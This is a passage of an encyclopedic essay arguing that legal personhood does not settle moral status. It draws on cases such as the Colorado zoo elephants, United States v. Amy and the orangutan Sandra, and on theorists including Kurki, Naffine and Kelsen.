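# Legal definitions of personhood and the moral status of nonhuman minds

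## Legal persons, moral status and the step from one to the other

A legal person is a being or organisation that a legal system treats as a person. Western lawyers have long divided the world into persons (human beings, companies and states) and things (almost everything else, including animals). Courts, legislators and scholars now argue about whether some animals, rivers and artificial intelligence (AI) systems should be classed as persons. In ethics, a being has moral status if it matters morally in its own right, so that others can owe it something. In disputes about animals and machines, people often treat the legal classification as evidence about moral status, or even as settling the question.

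A ruling from Colorado shows how far apart the two can lie. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an organisation that seeks legal rights for highly intelligent animals, petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Habeas corpus is the old procedure by which a prisoner, or someone acting for him, makes a court examine whether his detention is lawful. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the six justices who took part agreed that only a person can use the procedure and that an elephant is not a person. The petitioner, however, is a nonprofit corporation, and the definition of "person" that applies by default to Colorado's statutes includes corporations, along with trusts, partnerships and government agencies. (The court read the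 habeas statute more narrowly, as covering human beings only, so the corporation could not have petitioned for its own release either. Since nobody can lock up a corporation, the restriction costs it little.)

This difference matters a good deal in law. A corporation can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, while the elephants could not even be parties to a case about their own confinement. It is much less clear that the difference implies anything about how people ought to treat either of them. Seven biologists gave sworn statements that elephants have self-awareness and empathy, and one described chronic frustration, boredom and stress in elephants that lack exercise, variety and company. The zoo disputed the petition's factual claims, but the trial court had to take them as true at that stage. On that assumption, it accepted that the elephants would be better off in a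 sanctuary, but still dismissed the petition. The Colorado Supreme Court remarked that the legal question did not depend on its regard for the animals. Hardly anyone asks whether a subsidiary has lost out when its parent company winds it up for tax reasons, though people may ask whether its creditors or employees have.

### The terms

Visa Kurki's survey *Legal Personhood* (2023) describes two established categories of legal person. Natural persons are human beings who have been born. Artificial persons, also called juristic persons, include limited liability companies and states. Some legal systems use "legal person" only for artificial persons, but here the term covers both categories.

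*Legal Personhood for Nonhuman and Future Entities* (Hiebaum, 2025) distinguishes duties *towards* an entity from duties merely *regarding* it. Someone who slashes a great painting may wrong its owner, or breach a general duty not to destroy valuable things without good reason, but does not wrong the painting itself. An entity has moral status only if people have some duties towards it. Property law has the same structure. The legal theorist Ngaire Naffine (2003), in *Who are Law's Persons?*, points out that it is impossible to murder the family pet, although killing it can damage someone's property. Under property law, whoever kills the pet wrongs its owner, and whether they also wrong the pet is the question of moral status.

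A moral patient is a being with moral status, whether or not it can act morally itself. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. An ordinary adult is both, though some writers, including Hiebaum and Kurki, reserve "moral patient" for beings that have moral status and are not agents. Even among human beings, legal personhood does not require moral agency. A newborn baby is a moral patient and not yet a moral agent, but the law fully recognises it as a natural person. It can even have legal duties. Hiebaum gives the case of a child who inherits property and owes tax on it, which the parents pay in the child's name, though no one supposes that the child has a moral duty to pay.

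Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think sentience is enough for moral status, but that is a position in ethics and not part of the definition of either term. Others base moral status on being alive, on agency, or on relationships such as dependence on human care. Philosophers also disagree about whether all beings with moral status have it equally or in different degrees.

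Part of the confusion between law and ethics comes from the word "person", which has several meanings. In ethics a "moral person" usually means a moral agent, though some authors use the phrase for certain moral patients. In metaphysics the word is used in questions about identity, such as what makes a man of seventy the same person as the boy of ten. Someone who reads in a judgment that "an elephant is not a person" can easily take the word in one of these other senses. Gindis, in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, goes back to the word's original sense, a mask worn in a drama, and argues that in law a person is whatever has the capacity to attract legal relations. On that reading "person" doesn't mean "human being" or "rational being", and a firm needs no human qualities to be one.

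### What it is to hold a right

Definitions of legal personhood nearly always refer to rights, and the most important rights for this subject are claim-rights, which consist in someone else's duty towards the holder. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated this sense of "right" from looser ones. In Kurki's example, Jane has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her house, but the neighbour may still put up a tall fence because nobody has a duty to preserve her view. Jane only has permission to look, which Hohfeld called a privilege and most writers now call a liberty.

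If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right to be paid and Maria has a duty to pay him. The right and the duty are the same relation, described from each side. Philosophers of law agree that Ali has a claim-right, but they disagree about why he has it.

According to the will theory, Ali holds the right because he controls Maria's duty to pay him: he can demand the money or let her off. According to the interest theory, he holds it because her duty serves his interests, since getting the money is normally good for him. The interest theorist has to explain why Ali's landlord, who will get the money next, does not also have a right that Maria pay. The will theorist has trouble with anyone who cannot make choices. Suppose Ali dies and the debt owed to him is inherited by his infant daughter, who can neither demand payment nor waive it. An interest theorist says the right is now hers and a guardian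 looks after it for her. A will theorist has to say either that the guardian's choices somehow count as the child's or that she holds no right at all.

Animals are in the same position as infants, but permanently, and many will theorists conclude that they cannot hold rights. The interest theory can accommodate animal rights, because a sentient animal has an interest in not suffering and a law against cruelty imposes duties that serve that interest. Interest theorists still disagree, as Kurki notes. Joseph Raz denies that animals can hold rights because they are not of ultimate value, while Matthew Kramer thinks that they can. Their disagreement is ethical, not factual. The will and interest theories also differ over human beings. In *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki argues that the interest theory gives foetuses rights against certain forms of abortion, although most jurists agree that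 foetuses are not natural persons.

The claim that "animals have no rights" is therefore harder to interpret than it looks. Raz bases it on a judgment about the value of animals. A will theorist may mean only that animals cannot release people from duties, and can still hold that torturing a dog is seriously wrong because of what the dog suffers.

### Legalists and realists

If there is no agreed list of who holds rights, someone has to decide who counts as a person. Naffine found the literature on that decision confused and deeply divided. Some jurists see the legal person as a formal and convenient device of law, while others think it does and should approximate a person who exists outside law. In *Law's meaning of life* (2009), she describes the dispute as one between legalists and realists.

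The legalist view holds that "the legal person is a construct of law" (Naffine, quoted in Kurki). On this view, a being's capacity to think or feel has no direct bearing on whether it has legal personality, and there is no natural limit to what lawmakers may count as a legal person. The view fits commercial law well. Lawyers set up, merge and dissolve companies for many technical purposes, and a theory that required each company to have a mind or a soul would not explain this practice.

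Realists hold that law ought to find its persons and describe them faithfully. They differ about where to look, and Naffine distinguishes three kinds.

- Some look to reason. Their legal person is a rational agent who can answer for his conduct, which is also the kind of being that criminal law seems to presuppose. Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities fit this picture badly, and Naffine gives a whole chapter to persons of limited reason.
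- Others look to the sanctity of human life, often because they believe that human beings have souls. Ability then makes no difference, so infants cause no difficulty. The disputes move to the edges of human life, above all to the foetus.
- The remaining group looks to biology and thinks of persons as embodied, living creatures. Since Darwin this approach has had an unsettling side, because it presents human beings as one species of animal among others, and it can therefore support arguments for including animals as well as for keeping them out.

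Naffine thinks the first two lines of thought have had the most influence on where the borders now lie. In *Legal personality and the natural world* (2012), she argues that secular rationalists and conservative Christians, who agree on little else, have together kept law centred on human beings.

The case for realism is strongest where a court has badly misjudged who is a person. Kurki quotes the natural-law philosopher John Finnis on *Dred Scott*, the decision in which the United States Supreme Court held that black Americans could not be citizens. Finnis complains that the judges let the law's own theory of who counts exclude every argument about injustice. He thinks they should have started with a just account of who persons really are and interpreted the constitution accordingly. He says the same of rulings that excluded the unborn, though many people who accept his first example will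 reject that one. A legalist can condemn *Dred Scott* just as strongly, but will say that the moral criticism comes from outside the legal concept of a person and that judges may act on it only as far as their legal system allows. The two sides disagree here about where the moral argument belongs, but both assume a moral standard by which a legal classification can be wrong.

Kurki accepts Naffine's division but finds that it combines three separate questions: whether something *can* be a legal person, whether it *should* be one, and whether "legal person" is a distinct concept at all. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, someone may think that legal personhood is purely a human invention and that legislators should extend it to every sentient animal.

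### Three claims and one inference

That last combination shows why it helps to keep three claims apart:

- **Creation:** legal persons are creations of law.
- **Strictness:** law should use a strict criterion for personhood, such as being human or being able to bear duties.
- **Inference from legal to moral status:** a being that is not a legal person has no moral status, or has less.

Legalists claim that the law creates persons. This does not imply that legal personhood should be narrowly restricted. If anything, it favors the opposite, since lawmakers who face no natural limits may grant personhood as widely as they like. Restricting it is a policy that realists and legalists may both support without denying that animals matter. A realist may support it because he thinks that only rational beings are real persons, and a legalist because he wants clear rules or fears what animal personhood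 would do to farming and medical research.

People who think legal persons exist only because legislators and judges create them have less reason than most to infer an animal's moral status from its legal status. On their view, elephants are excluded because of what legislators and judges have done. The Colorado legislature could amend the habeas statute next year to include elephants, and the five at the zoo would have the same nervous systems and needs before and after the amendment. If their moral status depends on anything about them, the amendment would not change it.

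Set out in full, with C standing for whatever criterion a court or statute applies, it runs as follows:

1. A being is a legal person only if it meets criterion C.
2. This being does not meet criterion C.
3. Therefore this being is not a legal person.
4. A being that is not a legal person has no moral status, or has less than legal persons have.
5. Therefore this being has no moral status, or has less than legal persons have.

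The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Lawyers can test premise 1 against statutes and precedents, and its content changes from one dispute to the next. Premise 2 is usually a factual claim about the being. Premise 4 is a moral claim, and the one people tend to leave unstated. Hiebaum contradicts it by arguing that moral status is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. If it is not sufficient, a being can matter morally without being a legal person.

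A defender of premise 4 might make the weaker claim that legislators and judges have by now drawn the line in roughly the right place, so exclusion is decent evidence of low moral status. This claim is reasonable, but it requires more than realism. Realists say that law should match the persons who exist outside it. The weaker claim requires that law actually does match them, and that everything outside the category of persons matters less than what is inside.

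The words "or has less" create their own problem, although they seem to soften premise 4. If non-persons have less moral status than legal persons, then Missy and Kimba have less than the corporation that petitioned for them, and less than any shell company. Few people would accept that. The obvious fix is to compare the elephants only with natural persons. But natural persons are just the legal persons who are human, so anyone who makes this comparison still has to explain why being human should make the moral difference.

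## The formal definition: a person is whatever holds legal rights or duties

Jurists have most often defined a legal person as anything that can have legal rights or duties, without requiring that it be human. John Chipman Gray, an American legal scholar, wrote in *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909) that the technical meaning of "person" is "a subject of legal rights and duties". Around the same time, Sir John Salmond defined a person as "any being whom the law regards as capable of rights or duties", human or not. In 1987, Richard Tur called personhood an "empty slot" for anything that can have rights or duties. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, considers this the predominant legal concept of a person, and Barnes, in *Legal Person and Legal Personality*, quotes an English textbook to the same effect.

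Gray's formula joins rights and duties with "and", but he goes on to say that having either one is enough to be a person. He also meant the definition to apply broadly, and discussed gods, animals and objects that legal systems in Greece, Rome and medieval Europe had treated as persons. Medieval courts tried animals for crimes, which makes sense only if the animals had duties to break. By Gray's definition, those animals can reasonably be called legal persons under the rules of their time.

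The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen went further and identified the person with the rights and duties themselves. In a passage that Kurki quotes, Kelsen says that "man" is a concept of biology and "person" a concept of jurisprudence. A human being belongs to the world of what is, while a person is a set of rights and duties and belongs to the world of what ought to be. A woman therefore does not become a person by acquiring rights, because the person *is* the rights and duties that lawyers attribute to her. Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, connects this with Kelsen's general view of law. For Kelsen, a legal norm exists by being valid, and its validity comes from other norms and ultimately from one basic norm, never from facts in space and time. On this view, examining an elephant's brain cannot show whether the elephant is a legal person.

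### Four versions

Kurki groups these definitions together as the Orthodox View and distinguishes four versions of it:

1. X is a legal person if it holds legal rights *or* bears legal duties. This is what Gray meant.
2. X is a legal person if it holds legal rights *and* bears legal duties.
3. X is a legal person if it has the capacity to hold rights or bear duties, whether or not it has any yet. Salmond's wording is close to this.
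4. A legal person is itself a bundle of rights and duties. This is Kelsen's view.

Under Kelsen's version, no living being is a person, so the definition does not sort beings into persons and non-persons. The other versions do, but they classify beings differently from one another. The table assumes the interest theory of rights.

| | Newborn child | Animal under a cruelty law | Enslaved person in the antebellum United States | Company |
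|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights or duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rights and duties | Only if it owes something | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity for rights | Yes | No | No, at least in private law | Yes |

Some American courts have required both rights and duties when refusing petitions on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. Kurki finds this version hard to accept because it seems to exclude infants. The result is arguably stranger, because if a child who inherits property owes tax on it, as in Hiebaum's example, infants with taxable property would be legal persons and other infants would not.

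Definitions based on the capacity to hold rights or duties dominate in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, where some codes have a term for this capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit* in German). Capacity here is a status that lawmakers confer, not a natural ability. An enslaved adult was as able as anyone else to make and keep a bargain, but could not make an enforceable contract because the law of the slave states denied him that status. Infants have capacity in this sense although they cannot make decisions. Disability lawyers often use "legal capacity" to mean the power to make decisions about one's own affairs, so a baby can have "legal capacity" under one document's definition but not another's.

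Kurki objects that the capacity version suits private law and little else. A person needs some general standing before she can acquire rights through contracts and purchases. But legislators can protect her from murder by making it a crime to kill her, without first declaring her capable of having rights under criminal law. Kurki imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and enter into contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity for rights in the private-law sense, but it would be strange to call her a legal person.

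### Persons and things

The Orthodox View usually comes with a division of everything that exists into persons and things, with no overlap and no third category. Calling something a thing therefore means only that it is not a person. Classifying both an elephant and a teaspoon as things does not imply that they are otherwise alike.

Lawyers often credit this division to Gaius, the Roman jurist whose *Institutes* deal in turn with persons, things and actions. Kurki thinks this is most likely a mistake. Gaius was arranging material for students, and under "persons" he covers personal status, such as whether someone is Roman or foreign, or the head of a family. He also discusses slaves under both persons and things, so he can hardly have thought that nothing could be both.

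Kurki traces the strict division to Renaissance humanists, starting with Hugues Doneau (1527–91). Kant and Hegel gave it a prominent place in their legal and moral philosophy, and the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny probably did most to establish it in legal doctrine. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, then brought it into English-language jurisprudence. Defenders of the division therefore can't appeal to two thousand years of settled practice, though this history doesn't refute the division itself.

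Medieval outlaws are also hard to fit into the strict division between persons and things. In England and Sweden, an outlaw lost his rights, so under this division he counts as a thing, even though nobody could own him. Kurki thinks it more sensible to say that he was neither a person nor a thing.

### The discrepancy problem

Kurki's main objection to the Orthodox View is that it conflicts with what nearly all lawyers believe about who is a person, as soon as anyone spells out what a right is. He calls this the discrepancy problem. With the interest theory, the argument goes like this:

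1. A being is a legal person if and only if it holds a legal right or bears a legal duty.
2. A being holds a legal right if someone else has a legal duty that protects its interests.
3. Cruelty laws impose duties that protect the interests of animals.
4. Therefore animals covered by cruelty laws are legal persons.

American judges have repeatedly refused to call animals legal persons. Defining a person as whatever holds legal rights or duties would include them, and *Why Things Can Hold Rights* points out that it would also make foetuses legal persons already.

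The will theory avoids this conclusion but leads to a worse one. Animals cannot demand or waive anything, so cruelty laws give them no rights. But a newborn cannot do so either, so it has no rights and, unless it has some legal duty, is not a legal person. Every Western legal system treats newborns as legal persons. The definition, the two leading theories of rights and ordinary legal beliefs are therefore inconsistent, and a jurist has to give up at least one of them.

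Jurists also usually describe slaves as non-persons, but slaves in the antebellum United States had some protection under the criminal law and could appeal against convictions, which gave them rights on either theory. They certainly had duties. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney, who had written the *Dred Scott* opinion two years earlier, held that an enslaved woman named Amy fell under a federal law that forbade "any person" to steal mail. He wrote that a slave was property but also a person, and as a person had to obey the law and could be punished for breaking it. On Gray's definition, that liability alone made Amy a legal person, even though it only exposed her to prosecution.

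A defender of the definition might dispute step 3. American states began passing cruelty laws in 1821, and the early ones often aimed to protect public morals and owners' property. A duty that exists for the owner's sake gives the animal no right. This reply is weaker now because, according to Liebman, many cruelty laws protect animals for their own sake. He cites a 2014 decision in which the Oregon Supreme Court read its state's law this way, though the court later vacated the decision on procedural grounds. If Colorado's cruelty law also protects animals for their own sake, the five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo were already legal persons in Gray's sense when they lost their case.

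Raz's version of the interest theory would also exclude animals from personhood, but it makes the definition depend on a moral judgment about what animals are worth. Jurists adopted a formal definition partly to avoid such judgments.

Fasel, in *Shaving Ockham*, a review of Kurki's earlier book on the subject, makes the more promising suggestion that a legal person is a holder of *fundamental* rights. These protect the holder's basic interests, other people's interests cannot easily override them, and the holder or a representative can enforce them in court. Fasel bases this definition on a reading of Steven Wise and Gary Francione, two leading advocates of animal personhood whom Kurki counts among the adherents of the Orthodox View. Fasel thinks this classification is uncharitable, because both men acknowledge that cruelty laws may already give animals thin legal rights but connect personhood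 with stronger ones, which Wise calls "dignity rights" and Francione "respect-based rights".

Fasel tests this proposal against five beliefs that Kurki wants a theory to respect: all living human beings who have been born and are sentient are legal persons, animals and foetuses are not, slaves were not, infants and sound-minded adults differ in their legal personhood, and companies are persons. The proposal fits most of these beliefs easily, and the one about companies least well. Fasel says that many jurisdictions give companies some fundamental rights, such as the right to property, but Kurki reports that European fundamental-rights law typically leaves corporations out. The proposal is also less simple, because someone has to decide which interests are basic and how much protection is enough. Even so, it shows that the discrepancy problem mainly affects definitions on which *any* right,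 however slight, is enough for personhood. Kurki himself rejects the Orthodox View and replaces it with a Bundle Theory, on which personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties.

### Statuses and constructs

Some of the difficulty arises because lawyers use "legal person" for two different things. One is a human being who already exists and acquires a new legal status, as when a master freed a slave. The other is a legal construct, such as a subsidiary that a company sets up to hold some of its assets. The registration procedure that Gindis describes creates a new entity that can own property, make contracts and go to court.

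Kurki calls the construct a "legal platform": a named bundle of rights and duties that affect one another and are separate from those in other bundles. Jane Smith has one platform from birth to death. If her country allows one-person companies, she can set up another, "Jane Smith, Inc.", and do business under either name. If the company goes bankrupt over one loan, that affects what its other lenders get back, because all its debts belong to the same platform, but the lenders cannot normally take Jane's house. Jane's personal creditors, however, can usually get at the company's value, because she owns it. She can also sell Jane Smith, Inc., but she cannot sell the platform she was born with.

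Kelsen's definition describes platforms very well, whereas Gray and Salmond seem to mean the being that holds the rights. Naffine puts Kelsen in the same legalist school as Christopher Stone, the American law professor who argued that natural objects such as forests and rivers should have legal rights. Kurki thinks this grouping conflates two ideas. A forest exists before any law about it, so giving it rights would look like conferring a status on it, while Kelsen's persons consist only of legal norms.

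The ease with which lawyers create companies is rather weak evidence that lawmakers face no natural limits and can make a person out of any object they choose. A subsidiary does not exist until its founders register it, so nobody can first examine whether it has the right characteristics to become a person. That question can be asked of a forest, a chimpanzee or a computer program, because each exists before the law makes it a person.

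### Can anything be a legal person?

David Gunkel and Jordan Wales say unequivocally that AI systems can be legal persons, whatever the nature of the AI. A legislature, a court or a head of state only has to decide that a system has that status. Banaś explains the thinking behind this sort of view. For a legalist, something is a legal person solely because of a social fact, namely that the relevant community recognises it as one. Some philosophers of law add that legal institutions are artifacts, which people make for their own purposes. Because nothing limits those purposes in advance, nothing limits in advance what people may treat as a legal person.

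Kurki uses the name "Anything-Goes View" for the claim that the law can make anything a legal person. He objects with the example of a sip of coffee he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022. He finds it hard to understand what a statute making that sip a legal person would mean. The sip was over in a moment, nothing could be good or bad for it, and a guardian would have no idea what to ask for on its behalf. Anyone who agrees that the sip cannot be a legal person accepts that there are some limits and has to say where they lie. In Kurki's view, a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it. He thinks this mainly limits legal personhood to sentient beings and organised groups, with AI systems as a possible third case.

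A defender of the Anything-Goes View can answer that the coffee statute would be useless but not impossible. Parliament could appoint a trustee, give him a budget and let him sue in the sip's name. Kurki would accept that parliament can pass such a law, but he distinguishes between what legislators can enact and how scholars should explain the result. Some scholars hold that companies are nothing more than the humans involved in them, without questioning the validity of company law. Similarly, a statute that declares a river to be a person may be valid, yet the best explanation may be that it gives certain humans powers and duties concerning the river. Kurki's *Can Nature Hold Rights?* (2022) adds that legal positivists, who hold that the existence of a law does not depend on its moral merits, need not object. Several prominent positivists accept limits on what can hold rights.

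Raimo Siltala, another legal theorist, defends the wider view with religious examples. A sacred rock or a holy book cannot speak for itself, but priests can express its supposed will, and he thinks appointing a guardian or spokesman is enough for legal personhood. Kurki answers that whether the rock is a legal person depends on who is describing the arrangement. A lawyer stating the priests' duties may have to proceed as if the rock had a will. An outside observer who believes rocks have no will can say that the priests have legal powers and the rock has nothing.

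The Whanganui River in New Zealand is a real case of this kind. A 2017 act describes the river as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements, a description that reflects Māori belief. Someone who accepts it has good reason to think the river has interests, while someone with a secular outlook has less. They disagree about what exists, even before any question of law arises. Other disputes are ethical. Two people may agree that plants have no souls but disagree about whether anyone can wrong a plant.

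The dispute may make little practical difference, since the river's guardians can act for it on either description, but it does create a problem for the formal definition. Banaś points out that both the will theory and the interest theory base rights on facts that exist before law does, either the ability to make choices or the possession of interests. A jurist who defines a person as a right-holder and accepts either theory therefore accepts natural limits on personhood, even if unintentionally. Even Tur's slot can be filled only by something capable of having rights or duties. For this reason Banaś classes Kurki as a realist, though a much milder one than Joshua Jowitt, who thinks legal personhood is inseparable from a metaphysical criterion of personhood.

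A legalist who wants no limits needs a different account of rights, in which something has a right whenever the authorities say it does. That would also solve the discrepancy problem, because the law declares that infants have rights, while most cruelty statutes never mention rights for animals. But a "right" might then not protect anyone from anything.

### The case for a formal definition

Most jurists keep the definition despite these problems, and they have decent reasons. It is easy to state and teach. Kurki concedes that it draws a clearer boundary than his own theory, which treats personhood as a matter of degree. The boundary is clearest in ordinary cases, such as whether a newly registered company can sue a supplier, and these make up most of the courts' work. The definition also fits the vocabulary of civil-law countries, where the usual term for a legal person often literally means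 "subject of rights" (*Rechtssubjekt*, *sujet de droit*).

The definition is also flexible. American law treats corporations, ships and municipalities as persons without assuming that a ship can think. Naffine quotes Tur's remark that "there is no general law of persons", only a series of rules about relationships and liabilities. Legislators can therefore make something a person for one purpose and not for another. The Colorado court's narrow reading of "person" in the habeas statute depended on this freedom. Miller, in *The Concept of Personality in Private Law*, objects that this approach reduces legal personality to a set of labels that lawmakers attach to different objects. He argues that private law contains a genuine concept of personality, which the approach obscures.

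The reason most relevant to disputes about animals and foetuses is neutrality. Citizens disagree about souls, the value of reason and when a human life begins, and a judge who had to settle those questions before deciding who may sue would be taking sides. With a formal definition, a Catholic and an atheist can mean the same thing by "legal person". In *Byrn*, a 1972 case about foetuses, New York's highest court cited Kelsen and said that legal personality was not a matter of biological or "natural" correspondence. It held that a foetus was not a person under the Constitution.

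Finnis, who objects to *Byrn* on the same grounds as to *Dred Scott*, would not call that outcome neutral. He has a point, since the definition cannot be neutral about who gets left out, even if it is neutral about what "person" means. A legalist can reply that any definition requires somebody to decide who counts as a person. When judges say openly that personhood is a legal decision, voters who dislike the result at least know they can ask the legislature to change it.

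## Why moral status cannot be read off legal status

We can infer moral status from legal status only if the judges and legislators who decide who is a legal person have followed moral status closely enough. Sorting some familiar cases by both standards gives a first indication of whether they have.

| | Full legal person | Not a full legal person |
|---|---|---|
| Moral status | Adults and newborn children today | Enslaved people; wives under coverture |
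| No evident moral status | Companies; ships | Teaspoons |

The table leaves out animals because their moral status is the point in dispute, and a counterexample works only if both sides accept it.

Companies and ships are legal persons for practical reasons. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, separates instrumental reasons for legal personality, such as simplifying business and liability, from inherent ones, which appeal to an entity's moral worth. The usual case for companies is instrumental, though some theorists, including the philosopher Peter French, whom Chesterman cites, argue that companies are moral persons too. But a company might deserve blame for an oil spill without being something that people can wrong for its own sake. American law also treats ships as persons, yet breaking up an old tanker hardly wrongs the tanker itself, even if it may wrong its owner or the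 workers who have to handle the asbestos.

These cases show that a legal person need not have moral status. They do not refute the inference that an entity has less moral status, or none, if it is not a legal person. Cases in which the law did not treat human beings as full persons could refute it.

Under coverture, a doctrine of the English common law, marriage absorbed much of a woman's legal status into her husband's. Chesterman quotes the jurist William Blackstone: "husband and wife are one person, and the husband is that person". In practice, a wife kept some legal standing. According to the historian Joanne Bailey, whom Kurki cites, a husband took permanent possession of his wife's movable goods and managed her land, but he needed her agreement to dispose of the land. Still, a woman had much less legal standing after marrying than before, and she regained it if her husband died. Nobody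 now thinks that marriage made it less wrong to cheat or beat her.

### United States v. Amy

Slavery provides the harder cases, because courts sometimes had to say exactly what an enslaved person was. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), federal prosecutors charged Amy, a woman enslaved by Samuel Hairston of Patrick County, Virginia, with taking a letter from the Union Furnace post office. An act of Congress set a prison term of two to ten years for the offense. After the jury convicted her, Chief Justice Taney and the trial judge, sitting together as the federal circuit court, heard argument on whether she was a person within the meaning of the act, and Taney held her liable for the theft.

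John Howard, who appeared for Amy's owner, Hairston, argued that she was not a person under the act. A slave, he said, was in law a thing, with no rights and therefore no responsibilities. He argued that prison could not deprive Amy of liberty, since she had none, but would deprive Hairston of her labour. He added that if slaves did fall under the act, the Constitution would entitle them to a jury of their peers, which meant twelve slaves, and he thought this plainly absurd. Howard did not want Amy to go unpunished. Virginia could punish her under its own laws, and he told the court that "she ought to be whipped, and sent about her business".

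The prosecutor, John Gregory, asked the judges to look at her and said she was beyond doubt a human being. Howard replied that nobody had denied it. He said a slave was a natural person with "intellect, feeling, volition", and that these qualities made the slave so valuable as a chattel (an item of movable property). He compared the laws that protected slaves with the laws against cruelty to animals, and argued that neither gave rights to those they protected. But he also said that masters had "high and sacred moral obligations" to protect a slave's life and limbs. Howard had every incentive to say that nobody owed anything to a being without legal rights, yet even he separated the legal question from the moral one.

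Taney sided with the government. He pointed out that the Constitution uses "person" for slaves in three clauses, on the slave trade, on fugitives and on counting the population for seats in Congress. He also thought that exempting slaves would defeat the purpose of the act, because criminals could train them to rob the mails. The criminals themselves would escape punishment because a slave could not testify. Taney found that the Constitution did not entitle Hairston to compensation, because the government had to pay an owner when it took a slave as property to use as a labourer, but not when it punished a slave for a crime. He left open whether justice called for compensation anyway, which he said was a question for the political branches. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)* summarises the result as legal obligations for enslaved people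 and legal rights only for slaveholders.

None of Taney's reasons concerned what anyone owed Amy. He was interpreting a postal statute, and his reasoning would have held whatever he believed about her moral status. That status cannot be inferred from his judgment, which treated her as both a person and property. She was sent to prison because she counted as a person under the statute, even though "person" sounds like the kinder description.

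If legal status settled moral status, a legislature could never get a classification morally wrong. But the laws of slavery and coverture were mistakes. The fact that lawmakers have since corrected them does not support inferring moral status from legal status, because calling those laws mistaken means judging them by a moral standard that does not come from them.

### Sandra crosses a border

Legal status also varies from place to place. The orangutan Sandra was born in Germany, and a zoo there sold her to Buenos Aires in 1995, according to DW's *Orangutan leaves Argentina zoo for new life*. An Argentine association of lawyers and officials later sued the city, which owned the zoo, to have her sent to a sanctuary. In 2015 Judge Elena Liberatori ruled, as the Associated Press' *Orangutan granted human status settles into new home* puts it, that Sandra was legally "not an animal, but a non-human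 person with rights".

The rulings were more cautious than the headlines. According to the city's appeal court, which reviewed the case in *Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2016), Liberatori recognised Sandra as a *sujeto de derecho*, a subject of rights, and took the phrase "non-human person" from her own reading of a federal court's 2014 decision. The rights she identified were not to suffer cruelty or abuse, and she based them on Argentina's existing cruelty law. She did not order Sandra's release, but told the city to provide adequate living conditions, which a panel of experts would define. JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes her as saying of animals that "the first right they have is our obligation to respect them", which is close to the definition of a claim-right.

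Both sides appealed. The appeal court set aside the debate about non-human persons, because nobody in the case denied that the law protected Sandra from cruelty as a sentient being. The court could also hear the case without treating her as a person, because any resident of Buenos Aires may sue to protect a collective good, and it held that decent conditions for an endangered ape in a public zoo were such a good. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Orangutana Sandra*, the judges refused to send her to a sanctuary because the experts' reports persuaded them that a move was not in her interest. They ordered better care at the zoo, including regular stress measurements.

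According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the association's lawyers won an order for a larger enclosure, and after the city failed to provide one, Sandra was transferred to the Center for Great Apes in Florida. She arrived in the United States in September 2019 and reached the sanctuary that November, after 40 days in quarantine. The JD Supra article asks what her legal status was after the move, and presumes that she had entered the country on an international health certificate.

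That question leads to an argument against the inference:

1. Under Argentine law, Sandra was a legal person.
2. Under the law that applied in Florida, she was not.
3. If legal status settled moral status, she would have lost moral status on the journey.
4. The change of law did not alter anything in her that could ground moral status.
5. Therefore legal status does not settle moral status.

The first two premises are less secure than the press reports suggest. The appeal court avoided the question of personhood, and although American courts have refused to recognise other apes as persons, those rulings were not about Sandra. But the argument requires only that two legal systems could classify the same animal differently. Sandra's life did change a great deal in Florida, where she joined 21 other orangutans, but those changes came from the sanctuary. She would have had the same company if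 Florida's legislature had declared her a person the day she arrived.

Someone who bases moral status on relationships might reply that Sandra left one set of relationships and entered another. Her new keepers did take over her old keepers' duties to feed her and clean up after her, but this did not affect whether a person could owe it to her to feed her at all.

### The circularity argument

Suppose a legislator votes against a bill to make elephants legal persons because, she says, elephants are not persons. If she means "legal persons", and if legal persons exist only because lawmakers create them, then she is saying that the law should not make elephants persons because it has not already done so. Her reason would count equally against every proposed extension of legal personhood, including the emancipation of slaves.

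Kurki describes some legal classifications as "inference tickets", from which officials can draw further conclusions. If a house is legally protected for its architecture, for example, an official may conclude that nobody can tear it down. Kurki argues that legal personhood doesn't work this way on most definitions, because a lawyer has to find out what rights and duties a being has before concluding whether it is a person. On those definitions, anyone who says that elephants have no rights *because* they are not persons is reasoning backwards. The category of natural persons does work as an inference ticket, since a court that knows someone is a natural person may infer that she can own property and sue.

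Even where legal personhood does entitle its holder to rights, the fact that a being lacks it does not help decide whether the law should grant it. "This house is not protected" is a good answer to a builder who asks whether he may demolish it, but not to a neighbour who has asked the council to protect it. The Colorado judges were interpreting a statute, so the question before them was mostly like the builder's, and it is not circular to say that a statute covers only persons and that "person" in that statute means a human being. A legislature, like the council, can decide whether to grant the status, and so can a court that has authority to develop the law. Lawyers often disagree about whether a particular court should only apply the existing law or may develop it.

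A realist about persons can avoid circular reasoning because he holds that whether elephants are persons is a fact independent of law. To show that they are not persons, he has to show what they lack, and citing statutes does not help. Advocates for animals make the same mistake of relying on the law if they argue that Sandra, an orangutan, deserves rights because a judge called her a person.

### Finnis and the purpose of law

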